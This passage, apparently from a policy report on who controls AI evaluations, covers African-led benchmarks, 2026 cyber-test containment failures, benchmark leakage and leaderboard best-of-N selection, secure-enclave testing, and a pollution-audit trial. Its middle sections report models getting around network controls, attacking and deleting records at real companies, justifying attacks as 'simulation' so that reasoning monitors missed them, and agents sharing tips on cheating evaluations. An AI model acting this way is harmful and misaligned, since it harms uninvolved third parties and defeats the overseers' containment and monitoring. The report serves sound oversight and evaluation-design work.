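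Teams that controlled the design of their tests but not the infrastructure were only partly independent. For Uhura, the African research community Masakhane translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and used them to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The team published independently, but the companies could have ended its access, and it saw only the models' inputs and outputs. AfroBench and IrokoBench were in a similar position, and IrokoBench had support from five short-term sources.

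Where outsiders held both kinds of authority, African participants had little or none. Kenya's role was rated minimal in the July exercise, because it had a share in the design, and none in the February exercise. African clinicians were co-authors of the Barcelona ultrasound study, but only for collecting images. The researchers found no author with an African affiliation on a medical AI study by Georgia Tech and Google Research, which took its information about herbal remedies from published literature.

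Expensive hardware was not always the obstacle. The Barcelona team used a single consumer graphics card, and Sunbird's study needed only about 20 hours on powerful processors. In Adan and colleagues' view, the African hospitals lacked the combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority to run the evaluation themselves.

The finding about design and infrastructure rests on very few cases, since only three of the projects that ran models had African design and wholly external infrastructure. Two others in the same group, a critique of a medical benchmark and a literature review, did not run a model. Two of the twelve "projects" are Kenya's roles in the joint exercises, so the joint tests do not separately confirm the African results.

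The result also depends partly on the coding rules. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for Sunbird's processors, and the researchers count grants as the evaluator's own infrastructure. If they had treated the grant like a cloud company's credits, they would have rated Sunbird's infrastructure authority as partial, like Lelapa's, and probably its independence too. The result is therefore better read as a description of how these arrangements work than as a test of a theory.

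A gap in the public documents doesn't prove that something never happened. Reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Canada may have chosen not to run models, and Kenya may have agreed to specialise. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out how institutes negotiated their roles.

Under one proposal for joint tests, each participant would lead the testing for at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring, and would receive computing power and model access directly. Participants would also get written access terms lasting several years, and the right to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. The leading institutes could offer nearly all of this themselves for an open-weight model. For an unreleased commercial model, they could share their tasks and computers, but each participant would still need the developer's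 permission to test it.

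## Who keeps a test environment sealed off from the real world

When a developer lends an unreleased model to an outside tester, often with its safeguards off, the tester has to keep the model contained. In 2026, containment failed at a hired firm, at the UK's AISI, and at OpenAI, which was running its own test. In each case, a model trying to complete a hacking exercise acted against real systems or people outside the exercise.

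### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI meant to isolate its models from the internet during internal cyber tests in July. The models got around the controls and compromised Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that by the end of the month OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first announced.

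OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, all in environments run by the testing firm Irregular. After finding a fourth, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had also reached real systems from Irregular's tests. AISI's incident differed from these because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access.

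| Who ran the environment | Whose model | Internet access | Who noticed, and when | Scale | Who took responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Meant to be off; the models got around the controls | Hugging Face went public on 16 July, three days after the attack ended; OpenAI followed on 21 July | Hugging Face, other outside services and OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, for its own models and controls |
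| Irregular | Anthropic | On by mistake | Anthropic, from old transcripts, up to about seven months later | Four incidents in seven runs | Anthropic, for the fixes |
| Irregular | OpenAI | On by mistake | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | One website known by early August | OpenAI pointed to the test environment |
| Irregular | Meta | On by mistake | Meta confirmed it on 5 August, after a press report | One company | Meta pointed to Irregular |
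| Irregular | Google | Apparently on by mistake | Google knew by July about a test in May | Three companies | Google said the hacks did not warrant disclosure |
| AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | On deliberately | AISI's security team, three days after the behaviour began | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI, partly for its own design choices |

The companies reacted differently to what looks like the same fault at Irregular. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Capacity's *Three labs, one containment failure* (2026) reports that Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google confirmed the hacks in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to a running list kept by the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

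### A mistake that neither company knew about

In the Anthropic tests, Anthropic and Irregular controlled different parts of the environment. In its prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until late July. Checking every route to the internet beforehand would have exposed the mistake, and either company could have read the logs more thoroughly. Apparently neither was responsible for confirming that the machines were set up as the prompt described.

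The prompt also made the mistake more dangerous, because a model that has been told it has no internet access has a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied once the connection turned out to work. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

Irregular had given one fictional target company a name that matched a real website's address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. Anthropic reported in July that the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of data, and added in September that the model had also deleted records.

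OpenAI (2026) describes a very similar case in its own tests at Irregular. A fictional target again shared its name with a real site, and the model had again been told it was offline. Irregular reported the case to OpenAI two days after Anthropic had told Irregular about the first three incidents. Irregular's faulty environment had therefore exposed several of its customers at various times since at least January.

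The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls this a single point of failure. The article overstates the case by including the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's own environment. But a separate OpenAI incident did involve Irregular, and Google's admission brought the number of developers affected there to four. Semafor reported that Irregular had since cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new containment process.

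### Internet access by choice

AISI had no such misunderstanding, since it controlled both the machines and the prompt. It was testing seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs between them, which is too few runs to say much about any one of them.

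Those figures are also hard to interpret as rates because the live internet connected runs that were supposed to be separate. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused something that another company's agent had left online. A tester comparing models this way may therefore be partly measuring what earlier models left behind.

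According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. It did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But AISI says this mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went outside the task even when they had the instructions they needed.

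AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Willison was surprised that this one lacked them, and thought the attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising given an open connection and no safety filters.

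### How long it took to notice

AISI responded fastest. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within about an hour the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alarm came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI told OpenAI about its model's part on 3 August, the day before AISI published.

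Anthropic began its search on 23 July and found the first three incidents by the next day. The earliest of these dated from April. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic could not initially reach the third.

The company had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those six.

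Whoever runs an environment usually also decides whether the public hears about a failure. Google told The Wall Street Journal that its model's hacks did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt the second part of that argument. One of its research models had also stopped on its own, which Anthropic found encouraging in July. But when Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually kept attacking. Google's model may be more reliable, but stopping three times is weak evidence of that.

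OpenAI did not disclose another case before outsiders found it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were using the wiki to share tips on cheating in evaluation tasks, and OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

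A developer, a hired firm and a government institute have each failed to keep a model inside a test. METR (2026), however, said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Outsiders did try to get into METR's systems in two separate incidents, and in one of them, in March, they stole a key for using public models. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

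The record does not support handing containment back to developers. The attack that escaped an environment meant to be sealed happened at OpenAI, and when Anthropic examined its own sandboxes, it found misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside. The record also does not clearly support dividing control of the environment. AISI controlled the whole setup and made a poor decision about internet access, while in Irregular's case, no one had made that decision.

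### What Anthropic now asks of testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says outside tests had resumed under new conditions. They cover every organisation that tests a pre-release model with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, whose access keys stay outside the sandbox, and the tester checks all this before every evaluation.
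- Before the real runs, the tester has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model has to stop and report if it escapes.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable.
- Every prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, with limits phrased as instructions.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

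If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Anthropic first called these conditions "best practices" that it had asked partners to commit to, but by 9 September it was calling them requirements. It says it also follows them internally.

Most of the conditions address something that went wrong. A connection check would have caught the fault at Irregular, and a solvability check might have caught AISI's faulty prompt. Phrasing limits as instructions should help with some models more than others. When Anthropic added clues to the Opus 4.7 transcripts suggesting that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The earlier experiments with Mythos 5's transcript showed that it was harder to discourage.

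Monitoring is less reliable than the list suggests. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents and found that those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly insisted that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this too. A simple rule that blocks unexpected connections applies whatever the model claims, which is a good reason to put the network seal first.

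The conditions also cover only part of the problem. Willison suspects that the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still training the model, although he says he knows little about how such training works in practice. If he is right, rules for outside testers would not have applied to it. Anthropic has put a similar live monitor into its higher-risk training environments, some of which remained paused at the end of August. The company's security drive that spring had strengthened much of its own computing but, by Anthropic's account, had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

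### The UK institute's changes

AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the first phase of changes, made with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, which cyber tests used to have as standard and staff must now justify for each test. It also introduced real-time monitoring of tests and changed how it designs tests and their environments.

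The pause meant that AISI, Britain's main AI testing body, did not run its most dangerous cyber tests for about two months. This may partly explain why it did not test Mythos 5.1, though it did test GPT-6 Astra during the same period.

AISI had promised these changes, including checks that tasks could be solved by the intended route, on 4 August, almost four weeks before Anthropic published its own list. The tester had therefore arrived at much the same precautions without a developer imposing them. The main difference is that AISI's plan leaves the approval of internet access to AISI, while Anthropic's gives the developer a part in the decision.

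### Investigations by METR and others

Anthropic has an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement gives METR eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident too, but was still working out the scope.

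METR does not appear to have published the results of either review. Its closest publication is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers part of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe that work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's work with Redwood on the Hugging Face attack is the only finished outside investigation among these cases, and it focused more on how the agents behaved than on how the containment failed.

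The fullest public analysis of the AISI incident comes from separate studies that AISI and Anthropic, the two organisations most involved, published on 23 October. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

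Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. Otherwise a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test. AISI (2026) is stricter about containment, concluding that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same nine Mythos 5 runs. Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models did better because of training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The public knows about this disagreement because a tester outside Anthropic had its own transcripts and could run its own experiments.

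### When the developer sets the rules

The safety case for Anthropic's conditions is strong. The company is lending out models with reduced protections, for use in thousands of runs that reward persistence in getting around obstacles. If a model escapes, the damage falls on people who never agreed to take part, so a tester has little reason to object to checking network isolation before each run. Outside testing has also continued under the conditions. Help Net Security reports that METR and Frontier Design, as well as AISI, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

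But some of the conditions go beyond containment. Internet access affects how capable a model appears, so a developer that helps decide whether to allow it has some influence on the result. To decide, the developer will probably need to learn something about the planned test, which testers often have good reason to keep secret. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the developer gains a share of design authority over tests that others run. As worded, these conditions apply to government institutes as well as hired firms.

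Anthropic's own recreation of its incidents has no solution within the permitted scope, so an outside tester who read the rule about solvable tasks literally might avoid this kind of test. Anthropic could reasonably allow it in a fully simulated environment, and stating this in the conditions would help.

Small testers will also find the conditions harder to meet than AISI or METR would. Anthropic would ideally have them test the sandbox at length before they begin, with a second sandbox around the first. For a group like SecureBio, which had four days with OpenAI's Astra, this preparation could take up most of its testing time unless it could do the work in advance.

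A developer can enforce its conditions by refusing access, but testers have no comparable way to hold the developer to them. Anthropic says it follows the same rules, which is welcome, and METR's staff inside the company may be able to check this. A shared standard would be easier to trust if someone other than a developer wrote it and decided when to allow exceptions for internet access. The developer could still require a sealed sandbox and a working monitor without approving the test itself.

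Several organisations have started on parts of this. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and stopping conditions with testers, and to convene government institutes, evaluators and other developers. Irregular is preparing a white paper on containment. Australia's official cyber security website has guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop common practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. For now, an outside tester who wants an unreleased Claude model with reduced cyber safeguards has to accept Anthropic's version.

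## Who writes, hides and scores the test tasks

An outside tester can own every machine used in a test and still get a misleading score if the developer has trained the model on the tasks. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on very large collections of text that may include test questions.

Test questions seem to leak often. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence in 2024 that benchmark questions had reached the training data of roughly half of the 31 models they tested. In 2026 Schaeffer and colleagues found that this kind of contamination raises scores more in larger models. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues cite both findings and argue that contracts and promises not to store a tester's queries may not be enough to prevent leaks.

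### FrontierMath and the o3 score

Epoch AI, a research institute, had mathematicians write FrontierMath, a set of problems that take specialists hours and sometimes days. In December 2024, when the best score was 2%, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of them.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch requested this before announcing the benchmark in November and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not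 know about the arrangement.

OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu explained in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it "until our independent evaluation is complete".

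Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Several differences could explain the gap:

- OpenAI may have used more computing power. Its research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI had also published a lower figure, which matched Epoch's.
- OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness than Epoch's.
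- The two may have used different problems. The benchmark had 180 in November 2024, and Epoch ran a later set of 290.
- OpenAI had tuned the released o3 for chat and products, so it may not have been the model tested in December.

None of these explanations involves dishonesty. An outsider could not tell which was right, because OpenAI had run the first test itself. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, where OpenAI reported over 32% and Epoch got 11%, and notes that Epoch acknowledged lacking full insight into OpenAI's methods. Two gaps in the same direction suggest that the harness and computing power explain much of the difference. Epoch's o3 result is also weak evidence that OpenAI kept its promise, since a model that had memorised solutions would probably have done well in Epoch's harness too.

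Epoch promised to tell future contributors and the public from the start about sponsorship and data access. It also arranged for OpenAI to receive the 50 holdout problems without their solutions. Besiroglu had described this set as unseen by OpenAI, which was not quite right. A company with the questions can pay mathematicians to answer them, so the holdout protects better against accidental leaks than against deliberate cheating.

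### Twenty-seven versions on a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the main ranking shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the separate ranking for vision models, and that Google had tested 10. A developer could see its private scores and then publish only the version it preferred. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, and they disclosed this.

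LMArena ran the site and controlled the voting and scoring, but it let developers choose how many model versions to enter. Developers that served models through their own interfaces also received every prompt visitors sent to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

To measure the value of Arena data, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena, which runs Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the real ranking. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a developer can benefit from knowing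 what kinds of questions are on a test, even without knowing the exact questions.

The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer gains by picking its best score. The paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in its summary of findings but about 50 points from testing 20 in its detailed account of the simulation. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily, and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

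### What the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions, and each score equals the true strength plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each version has about a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 scores that much too high is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%.

On average, the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The best version therefore appears about 20 points better than it is, although it is no better than the other 26. The average gain for other numbers of versions is:

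- 2 versions: about 6 points
- 10 versions: about 15 points
- 50 versions: about 22 points

Even a limit of ten versions would leave three-quarters of the gain, because most of it comes from the first few. Collecting more votes works better, since quadrupling the number of votes halves the random error and therefore the gain.

An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points. LMArena correctly pointed out that the difference between the copies was within the margin of error. But four other models ranked between them, so a developer that published only the higher-scoring copy would have gained four places. By the same arithmetic, LMArena's estimate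 of 11 points for 50 versions implies an error of about 5 points, so the two sides may mostly disagree about how noisy the scores are.

LMArena also argues that private testing helps developers find versions that really are better, and that new votes soon remove the part of the score due to luck. Both points are correct. If the winning version collects as many votes after release as it had before, and the ranking combines them, a 20-point gain from luck falls to 10 on average. Safety tests rarely get this correction. A developer could test several versions and report the one with the fewest harmful answers, and luck would still affect the published figure unless someone retested that version.

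LMArena first promised to mark scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, the site, now called Arena, gives any model that a developer tested anonymously before release a preliminary score until it has enough new votes. Developers can still test several private versions and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time, but the policy includes neither rule.

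### Hidden test sets in 2026

Many benchmarks now keep most of their questions private. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, wrote 24,000 prompts for AILuminate, which tests responses to 12 kinds of hazard. It administers the test itself and keeps prompts in reserve to replace used ones. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 on a scale that rates how long a benchmark will remain useful, while the median for 26 benchmarks was 5. MLCommons was reporting on its own product, but the low median fits the evidence on leaks.

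Developers also publish results from tests they don't control. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash reports a score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 that came from ARC Prize, which runs the test and verified the result on a "semi-private" set of questions. Google DeepMind itself computed the score on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Readers have to check the notes to see which scores came from outside the company.

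NIST (2026) wants to act as a neutral host in its blind-testing programme. Organisations submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and taking part is voluntary. NIST runs the tests and will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model.

These arrangements work best when testers can run the model themselves, because testing through the developer's interface exposes the hidden questions to the developer.

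### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave lets someone run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so the computer's operator can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe one such system, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe another. Both follow roughly these steps:

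1. Someone starts an enclave on a rented machine. In Trask and colleagues' version, either the developer or the tester can do this. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software in the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software does. The chip signs these hashes with a key that depends on secrets built into it at the factory.
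3. The developer and the tester each check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. They then compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. This check is called attestation. If the software is open source, anyone can rebuild it and see whether the hashes match.
4. The signed report includes a new public key that the enclave has just created. The developer encrypts the model's weights and uses the public key to send the enclave the means of decrypting them. The tester does the same with the tasks. Neither side releases its key until the attestation succeeds.
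5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the tasks and computes the result.
6. The enclave signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the tasks and the scoring code. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the statement goes into a public log. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its keys.

A malicious program inside the enclave could copy the tasks and send them out. Both sides can rule this out if they can read all the code, but developers often regard the software that runs a model as a trade secret, and testers may want to hide their scoring methods. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data over a network.

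Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest-level software is closed. Trask and colleagues say the protection would fail if the manufacturer and the cloud provider worked together against a user. It could also fail if the chip's secrets leaked, and researchers have found several ways to attack earlier enclaves.

### Pilots and costs

The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, software that manages this kind of exchange. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. In place of their real secrets, the partners used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.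 People spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

Schnabl and colleagues measured the computing costs the following year. They ran a small Llama 3.1 model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave on Amazon's cloud could not use a graphics processor, so they compressed the model and ran it on ordinary processor cores.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark |
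|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics processor, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running in the enclave cost roughly twice as much as running on ordinary cores and about 48 times as much as running on the graphics processor. The paper puts the second figure at 21.7 times, but that matches the cost of four cores without an enclave. At the enclave's rates, a cyber run using 50 million tokens would cost $2,900 and take about ten months.

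Newer graphics processors can run enclaves themselves, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead to as little as 5 times. Trask and colleagues cite a much lower figure from the chipmaker NVIDIA, less than 5% of computing time, but did not measure the overhead in their own pilot.

That pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite into an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 processor. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with AILuminate prompts that no model had seen, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore AISI ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues do not report the model's scores or what the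 tests cost.

The protection was weaker than in the full design. Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary parts that the partners could not inspect or check automatically, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud. The method is meant to protect a tester from both the developer and the cloud provider, but Google was both. Google did not control everything, since Intel and NVIDIA made the protected hardware, but AVERI still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" implies.

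The pilot was also not a pre-release test, since Flash-Lite was a small model that customers could already use. In January 2026, before the pilot, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that enclave methods had to become significantly more efficient to be practical for frontier models. The largest models also need many processors working together, and connecting many enclaves creates new ways for information to leak, for example through the timing of messages between processors. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs, which matches the timings from 2024. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations using PySyft and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

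Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer, because the enclave would stop if a model altered its sandbox or harness. This safeguard would not have prevented the attacks from Irregular's machines, because the models used an internet connection that was already open, but checking the network settings during attestation might have.

### What a signed result leaves open

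A signed result shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of tasks, but not that the tasks were any good. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that on 12 June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and people had been quoting scores on them for more than a year. An enclave would have signed those scores without revealing the errors. Secrecy probably makes such errors last longer, because fewer people can look for them. A tester could reduce this risk by letting outside experts review the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing old tasks when it replaces them.

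The tester may also need more than a score. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave releases only one combined result, so the tester could not tell from it whether a model had cheated. In the Google pilot, AVERI could read the model's answers and graded them itself, which is safer for the tester but lets the tester see more of the developer's information.

Enclaves don't by themselves stop a developer from publishing only its best result either. It could test 27 versions, get 27 valid signatures and publish one. A public log of every test, including failures, would expose this. But in Trask and colleagues' system, the two sides decide in advance who receives the result, and they can keep it private.

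The tested model may also differ from the one customers get. Comparing hashes would reveal any change to the weights, but only if someone can obtain a trustworthy hash of the released model. Matching hashes would not show that the filters, system prompt and harness were the same unless the signed statement covered them too. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave. Their system can prove that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, and the accuracy gap in their results suggests they may not.

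Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in enclaves as well, so that each answer comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it. This would solve much of the problem, but the developer would have to run its whole service this way and repeat the audit after every update. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a less demanding method, in which outsiders use a model's answers to detect significant changes to its weights, though researchers don't yet know how reliable it is. Arena requires a developer that wants a ranking before its model is public to confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and removes the model from the ranking if it finds a difference.

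## What separate testing has done for honest results in other industries

Most outside testing of AI models is too new for anyone to have measured whether it makes results more honest. Older industries offer better evidence. They differ in who hosts a test, who picks the tester, who pays and who can repeat the test without warning. Researchers changed several of these arrangements at once in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

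### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and reported to the state regulator, which could order the factory closed or its electricity cut off.

The system had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

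Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly moved about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
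- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

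| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor who invents a reading in that range makes the plant look legal but not suspiciously clean. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings as over the limit, while 59% were over it in the repeat checks.

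The last row of the table comes from comparing the two sources across all pollutants. Under the old system, auditors reported 28.8 percentage points more readings within the limit than the repeat checks found. The new system cut that gap by 23.4 points, or about 80%, to 5.4 points.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the reform did more than attract honest auditors. A stricter comparison, which measured each firm against the repeat checks, gave a result in the same direction but was too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

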